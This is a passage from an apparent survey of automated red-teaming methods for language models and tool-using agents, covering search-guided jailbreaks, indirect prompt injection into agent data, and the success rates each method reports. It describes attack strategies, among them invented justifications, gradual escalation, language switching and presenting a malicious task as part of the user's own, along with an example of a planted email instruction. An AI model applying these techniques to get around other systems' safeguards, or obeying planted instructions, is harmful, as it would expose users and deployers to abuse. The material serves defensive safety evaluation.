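The guiding models described so far keep their weights fixed and adapt only through the text they receive. *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* presents DialTree, a method that changes the weights. The attacker, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, first learns to imitate 397 curated attack conversations. It then trains on 500 harmful goals against a target model with only 1 billion parameters.

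Practice conversations branch as in the tree described earlier, with four candidate messages at each node. The attacker writes private reasoning before each message and can see its earlier reasoning along with the dialogue. A classifier checks every answer from the target, and a conversation earns a reward of 1 if any answer crosses the harm threshold and 0 otherwise. Training then makes the attacker more likely to write what it wrote in the rewarded conversations and less likely to write what it wrote in the others. Branches that share an opening show what different next messages achieve from the same position.

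The complete DialTree attacker succeeded on 81.5% of 200 harmful requests, averaged over 12 targets, and on 71% against Claude Sonnet 4. It had one conversation of up to five turns for each request. The next best method averaged about 37%. The researchers turned off tree search for these tests, so the attacker's success depended on what it had learned to propose.

Branching contributed less than basic quality control. In smaller experiments on three targets, training without the tree lowered the success rate by an average of 9.8 percentage points. Keeping the tree but not discarding malformed and off-topic messages lowered it by 25 points. Malformed messages became a serious problem because training penalised everything the attacker wrote in a failed conversation, including correct formatting. Over time the attacker stopped following the format, and more than 70% of its outputs became unusable.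 The researchers fixed this by exempting formatting from the penalty.

The paper reports that, through training, the attacker discovered strategies missing from its 397 starting conversations, such as inventing a legitimate reason for a request, escalating gradually and switching between languages. Crescendo had already used gradual escalation, and it is unclear whether the other strategies go beyond published techniques.

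### Designing the whole system

*AgenticRed* (Yuan, Nöther and colleagues, 2026) delegates the most work to the guiding model. That model, GPT-5, writes the code for an entire red-teaming system, including how it generates prompts, what it does with failures and when it stops. For the office assistant, the system could decide whether to change the newsletter or the user's message, how many versions to test and which to combine.

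GPT-5 receives an archive of earlier systems with their success rates, along with functions for querying the target and the judge. In each generation it writes several new systems, and the one that does best in a short test on a few harmful requests gets a full evaluation and joins the archive. The systems also receive a record of prompts that have already failed, so that they avoid repeating those prompts.

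The best system succeeded against Llama-2-7B on 96% of the requests in HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. Adversarial Reasoning, the strongest human-designed method in the comparison, reached 60%. Systems that GPT-5 designed against small open models also worked on newer commercial models, with success rates of 100% on GPT-5.1 and 48% on Claude Haiku 4.5.

This success depended heavily on human work. The archive began with two systems, one of which the researchers had adapted from Adversarial Reasoning. When they restarted without it, progress stopped after the second generation. Over the original experiment's ten generations, GPT-5 used attack templates ten times, methods for splicing and altering old prompts ten times, and instructions against refusal phrases eight times. Yuan and colleagues attribute this repetition to the red-teaming papers in the model's training data.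 Most of the strategies they cite as "emergent" discoveries are techniques from those papers.

### What the proposals leave out

A guiding model learns about attacks from what people have written, so its first ideas will tend to resemble known attacks. It is more likely to suggest hiding an instruction in an email than exploiting a quirk of one company's mail system. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the abilities and biases of their component models limit which weaknesses their system can find. Searching for recent papers updates the model's knowledge, but only with what somebody has published.

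The history in the model's context supplies details of the particular target. In the office example, the guiding model learned from the history that the assistant had noticed the planted instruction. But a history full of emails can also lead the model to propose more ideas about email and never consider the assistant's calendar or shared files. Giving the model more history doesn't necessarily help. In the TextWorld games, Reflexion had a record of its previous attempt and still did no better than ReAct, which had none. Lu and colleagues suspect that the record had become too long for the model to use.

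With a tool-using agent, the guiding model also needs information about what the tools do. This usually comes from the tools' descriptions, which cover what the developer intended. The simulated mail tool's description doesn't mention its fault, and the history won't show the fault until something triggers it. None of the experiments in this section tested for such faults, because their targets were chatbots, vision-language models and games. It would be sensible to reserve part of the budget for random steps and add the results to the history. If a random request to archive the newsletter emptied the inbox, the guiding model could then use that result to propose ways to exploit the fault.

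## How does a language model decide which branches to keep?

Every proposal the search tries adds a branch, and no budget is large enough to continue them all. Suppose two tests of the office assistant are unfinished, with two user messages left in each:

- In one, the assistant has ignored the planted instruction and reported the deadline. Asked to tidy up, it offers to mark emails as read and asks which ones the user has finished with.
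- In the other, the assistant has cut its summary to ten words, which mention the contract but not the date. It adds that it won't leave the deadline out of a summary altogether.

A judge that scores only what has happened so far would rate the second trajectory higher, because the assistant has already left out something important. The first may still be the better one to continue, since a single vague answer could lead the assistant to mark the contract email as read.

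### Scoring the past and predicting the future

A ranker needs to estimate the trajectory's value, the expected discounted reward introduced earlier. The value function assigns this number to every trajectory:

V(*s*) = E[*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …]

As before, *s* is the trajectory so far and γ is the discount factor. *r*₀ and *r*₁ are the rewards for the next two turns, and E is the average over the messages the tester might send and the replies the target might give. If the only reward is 1 for a failure, and γ is 1, the value is the probability that the search will get a failure from this branch. The value depends on who continues the branch and how many turns are left, so even a promising conversation has a value of zero if no turns are left.

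A tester can estimate a branch's value by continuing from the same point several times. If three of ten continuations end in failure, the estimate is 0.3. When failures are rare, ten continuations often can't distinguish a useful branch from a worthless one. A branch with a true value of 0.01 produces no failures in ten continuations about 90% of the time. Asking a language model to read the trajectory and guess the value takes much less compute, but the model's guess may be wrong.

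Some papers define value by the best continuation instead of the average one. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) gives a partial solution to a mathematics problem a value of 1 if any continuation reaches a correct answer and 0 if none does. This definition suits a fixed problem but is less useful for an agent whose replies are partly random, because almost any trajectory could end with the agent failing if the tester were lucky enough.

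### Pruning in Tree of Attacks

Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Attacks*, extended PAIR, the prompt-rewriting method described earlier, into one that branches and discards. Their method, Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), repeats four steps up to ten times:

1. The attacker, Vicuna-13B, writes four new versions of each prompt in the tree.
2. The evaluator, GPT-4, deletes any version that no longer asks for the information sought.
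3. The program sends the remaining prompts to the target, and GPT-4 scores each reply from 1 to 10. A score of 10 counts as success and ends the search.
4. If more than ten prompts are left, the program keeps the ten with the highest scores.

Step 2 prunes branches by relevance, and step 4 prunes them by a judge's score of a reply the target has already given, on the assumption that a near miss is a good place to continue from. Neither step estimates a branch's value directly. In the office example, a relevance check would probably delete the request to archive the newsletter because it has no apparent connection with hiding a deadline, so the search would never trigger the fault in the mail tool.

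Mehrotra and colleagues tested variants of TAP on 50 harmful requests, with the November 2023 preview of GPT-4 Turbo as the target:

| Version | Requests that succeeded | Average queries to the target |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 84% | 22.5 |
| No relevance check | 72% | 55.4 |
| One new version per prompt, not four | 48% | 33.1 |
| Evaluator scores only success or failure | 86% | 23.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo as evaluator | 4% | 4.4 |

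PAIR reached 44% success with 47.1 queries. Branching made the clearest difference, even though the version without it had 40 fresh starts on each request. The relevance check more than halved the number of queries. Its effect on success is less certain, since the 12-percentage-point difference is only six requests. Mehrotra and colleagues suggest that without the check, off-topic prompts can fill all ten places in step 4, leaving no room for useful ones.

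The fourth row is the paper's closest test of ranking. If the evaluator can output only success or failure, every prompt still in the tree should have the same score, because a success would have ended the search. Step 4 then keeps ten of them arbitrarily. The success rate didn't fall, which suggests that the finer scores contributed little to TAP's results, although 50 requests are too few to rule out a modest benefit.

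GPT-3.5 Turbo failed for a different reason. It often labeled failed attacks as successful, and each of these errors stopped the search after a handful of queries.

The target models are now outdated. The newest one in the paper's main comparison is the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, against which TAP succeeded on 94% of the requests and PAIR on 78%.

### Monte Carlo tree search

When TAP deletes a prompt, the search can't return to it. Monte Carlo tree search keeps every branch and decides how often to visit each one. Cinquin and colleagues describe it in four phases:

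1. Selection: starting at the root, the program follows the most promising branch at each node until it reaches the edge of the tree.
2. Expansion: it adds some possible next steps there.
3. Rollout: it plays on from a new step to the end and scores the outcome.
4. Backpropagation: it updates the visit count and average score of every node on the path back to the root.

The averages are estimates of value from finished attempts, so they improve with more visits. *DAMON* (2025) applies this search to the turns of a conversation with a chatbot. *Better Red Teaming via Searching with Large Language Model* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) applies it to successive versions of a test prompt, with a harmful request at the root.

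Chen, Zhao and colleagues' method, BRT, uses a fine-tuned version of the open model Mistral-7B that they call a world model. A world model usually predicts how an environment will respond to an action. For the office assistant, it would predict the assistant's reply, so the search could try out a message without sending it. They write that their model predicts outcomes this way, but in their algorithm it writes the next test prompts and a separate judge evaluates the result. The paper is therefore not evidence that a language model can predict a target's replies well enough to guide a search.

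The model writes each prompt according to a style instruction, such as to be concise and ambiguous. Training maximises

*I*(*Y*; *A* | *X*) + α*B*(*Y*)

where *X* is the request, *A* the style instruction and *Y* the text the model writes. The first term, conditional mutual information, measures how much the text depends on the instruction. *B* measures how varied the texts are, and α sets the weight of variety. Without this dependence, choosing a different branch would hardly change the prompt, and the search would have nothing to choose between.

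On requests from HarmBench, BRT succeeded 90.0% of the time against Vicuna-7B, compared with 67.5% for TAP. Its lead was smaller on three commercial models, leading 60.0% to 55.6% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, 57.6% to 54.0% on Gemini Pro and 4.7% to 1.9% on Claude 2.1. On GPT-4 Turbo, TAP scored 45.6% and BRT 45.1% in the same table, although the paper's introduction describes BRT's performance on that model as state-of-the-art.

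Chen, Zhao and colleagues also removed parts of BRT and tested each version on Vicuna-7B. Success fell from 90.0% to 51.8% without fine-tuning (below TAP), to 10.0% without the reward mechanism, and to zero without tree search. They conclude that tree search is essential. But sending Vicuna-7B the harmful requests unchanged worked 20.0% of the time, so the version that scored zero had probably stopped working altogether and can't serve as the baseline. A fair baseline would have the fine-tuned model write the same number of prompts without a tree and send them all.

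### What a strong preference costs

In the selection phase, the program has to weigh branches that have done well against branches it has hardly tried. BRT uses a standard formula called UCB1, which gives each branch the score

*W*/*n* + *C* × √(2 ln *N* / *n*)

where *W* is the branch's total reward, *n* is its number of visits, *N* is the number of visits to its parent and *C* is a constant. The second term is a bonus that shrinks as the branch gets more visits. For an untried branch the bonus is infinite, so the program tries every branch at least once.

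UCB1 has no place for a guiding model's opinion of a branch before the first visit. A rule best known from AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, adds one:

*Q*(*a*) + *c* × *P*(*a*) × √*N* / (1 + *n*(*a*))

- *a* is a candidate next step.
- *Q*(*a*) is the average result of the attempts that have taken this step, or an initial guess if there are none.
- *P*(*a*) is the prior, the guiding model's preference for the step before any attempt. The priors of all the candidates add up to 1.
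- *N* is the number of attempts that have passed through the current node, and *n*(*a*) is how many of them took step *a*.
- *c* is a constant that sets the weight of the bonus.

Suppose the guiding model strongly prefers asking the office assistant to tidy up over asking it to archive the newsletter. The first request has a prior of 0.99 and a steady value of 0.3. The second has a prior of 0.01 and an initial value of 0. With *c* = 1, and all *N* attempts so far spent on the first request, the scores are

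0.3 + 0.99 × √*N* / (1 + *N*) for tidying up, and

0.01 × √*N* for archiving.

Archiving doesn't have the higher score until *N* reaches 1,089, when its score is 0.33 and the other is 0.32997. The program therefore makes about 1,090 attempts before it tries the request that would expose the fault. If both priors were 0.5, it would try archiving after two attempts. If the prior for archiving were zero, its score would stay at zero and the program would never try it. UCB1 with *C* = 1 would have used about 80 of the first 1,090 attempts on archiving, even if none of them worked.

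Dropping the prior altogether would be a mistake, because a good one saves many wasted attempts. A tester can limit the damage from a bad prior by dividing a small part of it equally among the candidates. If 10% is divided evenly between the two requests, archiving gets 0.059 instead of 0.01, and the wait falls from 1,089 attempts to 53. No selection rule can help with a step that was never proposed, because it has no branch to visit.

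### How accurate the ranker has to be

Re-ranking, also called best-of-N, is a simpler alternative to tree search that generates several complete attempts, scores them all and chooses the best. *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?* (Chen, White and colleagues, 2024) compares the two methods on writing database queries and solving school mathematics problems. CodeLlama-13B wrote the programs, and a ranker scored them. To control the ranker's accuracy, the researchers started with scores based on the correct answers and inverted a fixed share of them at random.

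When the ranker was 80% accurate or less, tree search did worse than re-ranking. At about 90% accuracy, tree search improved sharply and began to outperform re-ranking. It was also at least 10 to 20 times slower, mainly because it repeatedly completed partial programs to score them.

Tree search needs such an accurate ranker partly because ranking errors accumulate. Suppose, as a simplified example, that a search keeps one branch at each of six steps and can't recover from a wrong choice. If each choice is right 80% of the time, the search stays on a good path with probability 0.8^6, or 26%. At 90%, the probability is 53%. Re-ranking makes only one choice, at the end, when the most information is available. Keeping several branches reduces the risk but requires more attempts.

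Real language models made weaker rankers. Shown one correct and one incorrect program, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the correct one a higher score in 67.0% of pairs on Spider, an easier set of database questions, and 64.3% on Bird, a harder one. When it also received the results of running the programs, accuracy rose to 90.0% and 89.2%. Even so, tree search gained almost nothing:

| GPT-3.5 Turbo as ranker, with program results | Re-ranking | Tree search |
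|---|---|---|
| Correct on Spider | 67.0% | 66.0% |
| Correct on Bird | 22.3% | 22.7% |
| Time per question on Bird | 17.9 s | 262.8 s |

With a perfect ranker, tree search would have reached 76.2% on Spider and re-ranking 71.0%. The 90% threshold is therefore not a guarantee. One reason is that a search keeps producing new programs, and the ranker may overrate wrong ones it hasn't seen before, as Chen, White and colleagues point out. The more encouraging result for red-teaming is that the ranker improved considerably when it was given information about what happened in the environment. A ranker of agent trajectories should be given the tool outputs and the state of the mailbox as well as the conversation.

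*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) still lists 90% accuracy as a condition for tree search on complex problems. *Self-Improving Language Models with Bidirectional Evolutionary Search* (2026) says that tree search can need fewer samples than best-of-N when the signal at each step is informative. Cinquin and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on 23 benchmarks, with a ranker trained to score individual reasoning steps. Choosing the best of eight complete solutions gave 72.7% accuracy. Monte Carlo tree search gave 71.2%, and beam search, which keeps a fixed number of partial solutions at each step, gave up to 71.9%. Neither result differed significantly from best-of-eight. Always continuing the highest-scoring partial solution gave 46.0%.

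The ranker was least reliable early in a solution. Its scores correlated at about 0.5 with whether the answer was right near the end of a solution, but only at about 0.37 ten steps earlier. Cinquin and colleagues think this explains why Monte Carlo tree search performed relatively well, since their version used only the scores of finished solutions. A red-teaming search could likewise run each branch to the end before ranking it, if it can make the extra attempts.

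These results are hard to apply to attacks on agents, partly because a mathematics model has to commit to one answer, whereas a red-teamer can check every finished attempt and keep all the failures. In Cinquin and colleagues' experiment, at least one of the eight solutions was correct 79.8% of the time, so plain repetition competes better with guided search when there is a reliable final check. But if failures are so rare that no complete attempt contains one, there is nothing to re-rank, and a search that builds on partial progress is more useful.

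The other obstacle is that a model's accuracy at spotting faulty programs is weak evidence that it can predict what an office assistant will do two messages later. A tester could measure this by restoring saved trajectories, continuing each one many times, and checking whether the ranker prefers those that fail more often. Telling a branch with a value of 0.3 from one with a value of 0.1 takes about 59 continuations of each, by the sample-size formula used earlier for comparing searches. That is many runs, but the same set of trajectories could test any number of rankers.

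### A small ranker that learns from results

A much smaller neural network can do the ranking instead of a language model. In *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026) use one to choose which instruction to give the attacker. The network has 2,201 adjustable numbers, millions of times fewer than a typical language model. Each instruction combines one of about 50,500 harmful requests with one of about 13,300 jailbreak tactics, all collected from the internet.

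In each trial, the program draws 500 combinations at random and converts each into 20 numbers that represent its meaning. The network predicts how likely each combination is to succeed and how uncertain that prediction is. The program then draws a random score for each combination from a bell curve centered on the prediction, with a spread set by the uncertainty, and picks the combination with the highest score. An uncertain combination therefore sometimes beats one with a better predicted chance of success. The attacker, Mixtral 8x7B, writes the attack, a judge model evaluates the target's reply, and the network learns from the verdict. This method is called a contextual bandit. Because each trial is a single exchange, a combination's expected reward is also its value, so the network is in effect a learned value function.

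Zymet and colleagues compared it with random combination, keeping the attacker, target and judge the same. They tried one version that explores widely and another that concentrates on what has worked. These are the results of 10,000 trials each against Llama 3 70B:

| Choice of instruction | Successful attacks | Different harmful requests among them |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 876 | 864 |
| Bandit, wide exploration | 1,552 | 1,321 |
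| Bandit, concentrated | 4,500 | 1,052 |

This is much better evidence for ranking than the experiments with TAP or BRT, because only the choice of instruction changed. The bandit also helped against two other targets. But the best version differs between the two columns. The concentrated bandit had five times as many successes as random choice but only 22% more distinct requests, so a tester who wants to know how many kinds of request succeed would do better with wide exploration. Part of the gain could also come from the network learning what the judge wrongly accepts, since it learns only from the judge's verdicts.

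The network's training carried over to another target. After training against Mistral-7B, the concentrated version succeeded in 25.4% of trials against Llama 3 70B without further training, compared with 8.8% for random choice. In a separate test on HarmBench against the same target, the bandit succeeded on 93.4% of requests and AutoDAN-Turbo on 67.2%. This test allowed up to 150 attempts per request and didn't include random choice, so it doesn't show how much the ranking contributed.

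The network adds almost no running time, whereas a language model would have to read all 500 candidates in every trial. But the network starts with no knowledge of attacks and needs thousands of verdicts to learn about them. A search as short as those in the simulated office would end before the network had learned much. The bandit also ranks only opening instructions for chatbots. To rank half-finished episodes with an agent, it would need a compact description of the whole trajectory, including what the tools returned, and a way to credit an early step for a failure several steps later.

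## Does guidance find more failures in tool-using agents?

Agents give a guiding model more to learn from than chatbots do, because the environment shows whether each tool call worked. *T-MAP* (March 2026) tests whether a language model writes better attacks when it has a record of these calls and their results. It keeps an archive of different kinds of attack and reuses ideas from one kind in another.

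### An archive with one attack of each kind

The archive comes from MAP-Elites, an algorithm that Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, designed to find the best solution of every kind instead of a single winner:

1. The user chooses features that distinguish solutions, and the program divides them into a grid.
2. The program picks a stored solution at random and alters it.
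3. It scores the new solution and finds the cell that matches its features.
4. The new solution takes the cell if the cell is empty or if it beats the current occupant, known as the elite.

Unlike Go-Explore's archive, this one holds complete solutions. In red-teaming these are finished prompts, and every test starts from the beginning.

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy et al., 2024) applied the algorithm to chatbots. Its grid combines ten risk categories, such as criminal planning, with ten attack styles, such as role-play. A Llama 2 70B model rewrites a stored prompt to suit another cell. A judge based on the same model then decides whether the chatbot's reply is more unsafe than its reply to the prompt already in that cell. The program picks the cell before the model writes anything, so the model's biases can't cause some categories to be neglected.

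After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the 100 stored prompts drew unsafe replies from Llama 2 7B. Two simpler versions did worse, one that wrote every prompt from scratch and one that revised prompts only within their own cells. The same model wrote the prompts in all three versions, so the advantage came from reusing attacks across cells. Samvelyan and colleagues also compared Rainbow Teaming with PAIR, using the same attacker model for both. PAIR wrote 2,000 prompts and succeeded on 11 of 100 harmful behaviours, while Rainbow Teaming wrote 1,000 and succeeded on 41. With a different classifier, the counts were 1 for PAIR and 7 for Rainbow Teaming.

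### How T-MAP uses the record of tool calls

*T-MAP* has eight kinds of harm and eight attack styles, which makes 64 cells. The attacker is the user, so each prompt is a harmful request and there is no planted text. Suppose the tester plays a dishonest user who wants the office assistant to email colleagues a false deadline for the contract. The search works like this:

1. The guiding model, DeepSeek-V3.2, writes a prompt for each cell, and the agent runs them all.
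2. The program picks a parent cell whose prompt the agent didn't refuse, and a destination cell at random. Here the destination combines misinformation with a false claim of authority.
3. The guiding model reads both trajectories and writes down what helped the parent's prompt and what held back the destination's. The assistant may have tried to send the email before looking up any addresses.
4. The guiding model writes a new prompt for the destination. It has both diagnoses and a graph that counts, for each ordered pair of tools, how often going from one to the other worked or failed, and why. The graph might show that sending an email usually works after a contact search and usually fails without one.
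5. The agent runs the prompt, and the guiding model grades the trajectory on the four levels described earlier, from refusal to complete harm. A prompt that reaches a higher level than the current elite replaces it.
6. The guiding model labels each transition between tools as a success or a failure, the program updates the graph, and the search returns to step 2.

Under the instructions for step 4, the model should also prefer plans of one to four tool calls and avoid transitions that have often failed. This is reasonable when attempts are limited, but it makes the search less likely to find failures that need a longer sequence of calls.

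### The main comparison

The agent under test ran GPT-5-mini in five environments: a code runner, Slack, Gmail, a web browser and a file system. Apart from the zero-shot method, which wrote one prompt per cell, each method had 300 prompts per environment. These are averages over the five environments:

| Method | What the guiding model works from | Refused | Harm fully realized | Distinct successful tool sequences |
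|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | Risk, style and tool descriptions | 87.8% | 1.9% | 1.2 |
| Repeated trials | The same, with several attempts | 63.1% | 10.0% | 6.0 |
| Iterative refinement | The cell's own last trajectory and the judge's analysis | 50.3% | 15.6% | 9.2 |
| Standard evolution | A prompt from another cell | 23.1% | 32.5% | 12.8 |
| T-MAP | Diagnoses of two cells and the tool graph | 12.5% | 57.8% | 21.8 |

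The percentages are shares of the 64 cells, based on the best prompt in each, so 57.8% means about 37 cells. Zero-shot is a weak baseline because the other methods had almost five prompts per cell. If each prompt independently has a 1.9% chance of success, at least one of five will succeed about 9% of the time (1 − 0.981^5). Repetition alone could therefore explain the 10.0% for repeated trials.

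Standard evolution follows Rainbow Teaming and is the most informative baseline. It got past most refusals, but in 44% of cells the agent neither refused nor completed the harmful task. T-MAP reduced that share to 30%.

The researchers repeated the experiment with three random seeds, which makes the result far more reliable than most comparisons on the simulated office agent. T-MAP had the highest average in every environment. Across the five environments, T-MAP averaged about 55% and standard evolution about 22%, so the table makes the strongest baseline look better than these averages do.

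T-MAP also found 1.7 times as many distinct tool sequences as standard evolution, but it had 1.8 times as many successful cells, so the extra variety may simply come from having more successes. Different measures of variety can also disagree. *Distributed Quality-Diversity Search for Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) found that one search produced prompts with a wider spread of meanings while another produced more distinct clusters, and advises against reducing diversity to a single number.

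A clearer difference appeared when the agent could use several services at once, such as Gmail and the file system. T-MAP found that 46% of its distinct tool sequences crossed from one service to another, compared with 14 to 23% for the other methods. Failures that involve several tools seem to be common. *ChainFuzzer* (2026), which extracts chains of tools that lead to high-impact operations, reports 365 vulnerabilities in 19 of 20 agent applications, and 83% of these vulnerabilities require more than one tool.

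### Limits of the T-MAP result

Each elite is the best of several attempts, and the search runs each prompt only once. A prompt may have been kept because of a lucky reply, so the 57.8% doesn't measure how often the stored attacks would work again.

The methods also used different amounts of computation, even though they had the same number of prompts. In every round, T-MAP calls the guiding model for two diagnoses and a graph update, which standard evolution does not do. *T-MAP* reports that its method costs $4 to $14 per environment but doesn't compare methods at equal cost.

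Because DeepSeek-V3.2 also judged the attacks it wrote, its errors could affect both the search and the score. As a check, four human annotators graded each of 96 trajectories. Their grades had a Spearman correlation of 0.831 with the model's, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The model was somewhat stricter than the annotators and graded 29.8% of the trajectories they considered fully realized as only partial successes. This strictness makes it less likely that the model inflated the headline figure. However, all 96 trajectories came from T-MAP, so the check doesn't show whether the model was equally strict with the other methods.

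The test environments also lacked safeguards that real deployments often have, such as permission checks and user confirmation. An office assistant that asks the user before emailing the whole company would stop some of these attacks.

### Whether the execution record helps

*T-MAP* tested its two additions by removing each in turn. In this experiment, the full method realized the harm in 58.40% of cells. Without the tool graph, the rate fell to 45.71%, and the share of attacks that ended in errors rose from 11% to 20%. Without the diagnoses, the rate was 49.81%, and refusals rose from 12% to 16%. The graph seems mainly to help the model write attacks the agent can carry out, and the diagnoses seem to help it get past refusals.

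The three-seed results suggest that these differences are not noise. If the environments vary independently, T-MAP's average over all five has a standard deviation of about 2.3 percentage points between runs, compared with drops of 12.7 and 8.6 points. The experiment is evidence that recorded feedback helps a language model propose attacks. It doesn't measure what the language model contributes, because one proposed the attacks in every version.

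Zhou, Elgohary and colleagues (2025), in *SIRAJ*, tested feedback more directly. GPT-5 wrote test cases for 16 simulated agents, some with a malicious user and others with malicious text in the environment. DeepSeek-R1 then had three attempts to rewrite each case that the agent had refused. These are the shares of initially refused cases that eventually succeeded:

| What DeepSeek-R1 could see | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 | o4-mini |
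|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from earlier attempts | 34.2% | 45.7% | 37.6% |
| Its earlier test cases | 37.8% | 47.3% | 49.6% |
| Its earlier test cases and the agent's trajectories | 45.6% | 52.2% | 55.8% |

Adding the trajectories raised the success rate by 5 to 8 percentage points. The gain over a whole test campaign was smaller, because about half of the original cases worked against GPT-5-mini without rewriting. With those cases included, the success rate rose from 69.0% to 72.6%.

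Feedback also made the original test cases more varied. When GPT-5 was given the cases it had already written for a risk, the average number of distinct tool sequences per combination of agent and risk category rose from 18.3 to 28.4.

Zhou, Elgohary and colleagues then trained a much smaller attacker, Qwen3-8B, to imitate DeepSeek-R1. They had DeepSeek-R1 organise its reasoning under four headings: what the test case is for, why earlier attempts failed, which strategies to use and how to apply them. They trained the small model on 1,950 successful attacks and then with reinforcement learning. Its success rate against GPT-5-mini rose from 25.9% to 49.7%, which roughly matches DeepSeek-R1 with the same headings (50.3%) and exceeds DeepSeek-R1 without them (45.6%). It did worse than DeepSeek-R1 on agents whose tools were all missing from its training data. Its main advantage is that it needs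 less compute, since it has 8 billion parameters to DeepSeek-R1's 671 billion and writes about a third as much text.

Both studies used a language model as the judge. *VeriGrey* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) used AgentDojo and its program checks instead. VeriGrey plants text in the data an agent reads and records which tools the agent calls in response. A planted text that causes a new sequence of calls stays in the search even if the attack fails, and one that leads the agent to call a new tool gets more rewrites.

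VeriGrey's search could run the agent 100 times for each of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks, which had an average of 8.7 malicious tasks each. With GPT-4.1 as both the agent's model and the attacker, VeriGrey achieved 70.7% of the malicious tasks, compared with 59.6% without feedback from the tool calls. On the hardest tasks, removing this feedback cut the rate by half, from 43.3% to 21.6%. This fits the earlier argument about sparse rewards, since long tasks offer the fewest complete successes to learn from.

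Instructions to the attacker mattered more than feedback. When Zhang and colleagues stopped telling GPT-4.1 to present the malicious task as a necessary part of the user's own task, the success rate fell to 44.0%. VeriGrey's simpler baseline reached 37.7%, so much of VeriGrey's lead comes from a technique that people devised.

Feedback seems to matter for chatbots too. In a trial by Yuan and colleagues, GPT-3.5 designed attack systems that could not query the target or the judge. The success rate against Llama-2-7B stayed between 0 and 2% over three generations, although GPT-3.5's weakness as a designer could also explain this.

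### How much the search adds in AgentVigil

*AgentVigil* (Wang, Siu and colleagues, 2025) gives the language model a smaller role. The method also plants text in an agent's data, starting from attack templates that people gathered from research and online sources. A small model, GPT-4o-mini, rewrites a template in one of five general ways, such as shortening it or combining it with another. The model receives no diagnosis of what went wrong.

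AgentVigil chooses which template to rewrite using UCB1, the formula BRT also uses. A template's score is its success rate plus a bonus for breaking tasks that no earlier template had broken. The templates form a tree in which each rewrite branches from its parent. The paper calls this method Monte Carlo tree search, but the tree records the history of rewrites, not possible conversations.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on AgentDojo and on VWA-adv, a set of tasks for agents that browse the web. The search wrote 30 new templates for AgentDojo and 100 for VWA-adv. The table shows the share of tasks on which an attack succeeded:

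| Test | Benchmark's handcrafted attacks | AgentVigil's starting collection | After the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, agent running o3-mini | 38% | 63% | 71% |
| VWA-adv, agent running GPT-4o | 36% | 54% | 70% |

The paper describes the final results as nearly double the baseline. On AgentDojo, however, 25 of the 33 points gained came from the better starting collection of templates, before GPT-4o-mini wrote any new ones. The search added 8 points there and 16 on VWA-adv. Any extra templates would have produced some of the search's gain, since each new one is another chance to break a task.

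To see whether selection helped, the researchers replaced it with random choice and kept the same model as the writer. Progress slowed markedly. This supports learning from results, but the experiment did not test a language model's ability to rank attacks, because a formula did the ranking.

The attacks transferred poorly to some other models. On the AgentDojo tasks used in the search, the best templates succeeded 22% of the time against GPT-4o, the same rate as the handcrafted attacks. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they succeeded 3% of the time, compared with 12% for the handcrafted attacks. The search had found templates that worked on o3-mini, so a developer with a different agent would need to run it again.

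### Searches without a language model

Every search in the experiments with T-MAP, SIRAJ, VeriGrey and AgentVigil uses a language model to propose attacks. The handcrafted attacks in AgentVigil's comparison are fixed texts and involve no search. For T-MAP, a suitable baseline would be a program that splices together stored prompts and fills in templates from the tool descriptions, with the same 300 attempts and the same judge. Without that baseline, we can't say how much of the 57.8% depends on having a language model write the prompts.

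*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's tests of its Gemini models, including an attack called Beam Search that doesn't use a language model to write proposals. The attack starts with a plain malicious instruction and tries adding random tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes, keeping only those that make the target more likely to produce the harmful function call. This requires access to the target's output probabilities, which an outside attacker often lacks.

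Another of their attacks, Actor-Critic, uses the same probabilities but has one language model write the planted text and another suggest improvements. Comparing it with Beam Search comes close to testing what a language model adds by proposing the text, but the attacks also differ in that Actor-Critic can rewrite the whole text, while Beam Search can only add to the end.

Shi and colleagues also adapted TAP, the branching method described earlier. They found that its judge's scores were not useful for this task because an agent either makes the harmful call or doesn't, leaving little to grade. They replaced the language model judge with a simple calculation that ranks attempts by how few edits would turn the agent's output into the harmful call.

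The results of such comparisons may change with each new target. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that Actor-Critic and Beam Search worked less well against Gemini 2.0 Flash than against Gemini 1.5 Flash. It also warns that the newer model's greater capability can help attacks written in natural language, such as TAP. A random search that matches a language model against one version of an agent could therefore do worse than the language model against the next version.

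## Does the gain come from the search procedure or from the model's judgement?

A guided search can beat a simpler one because the guiding model makes good decisions, or because the search distributes its attempts better. Suppose a tester keeps four conversations with the office assistant open at once and drops the least promising ones at every turn. They will probably find more failures than someone who follows a single conversation, but dropping conversations at random might have worked nearly as well. Jao and Lampinen measured the difference, using an auditing tool called Petri as their baseline.

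### How Petri runs an audit

Petri is open-source software for testing how a model behaves in a wide range of invented situations. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) introduced the first version with 111 seed scenarios and a trial on 14 models. Each audit involves an auditor (the guiding model), a target and a judge. Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts* sets out the cycle:

1. The auditor reads a seed scenario, usually a paragraph about the behaviour to test and how to go about it.
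2. It writes the target's system prompt, declares the tools the target can call and sends the first message as the user.
3. The target replies, and may call a tool. No real tool runs, so the auditor makes up the result.
4. The auditor sends another message, or rolls the conversation back to an earlier point and tries something else.
5. When the auditor ends the conversation or the turns run out, the judge reads the whole transcript, including abandoned branches, and scores the target from 1 to 10 on each behaviour of interest.

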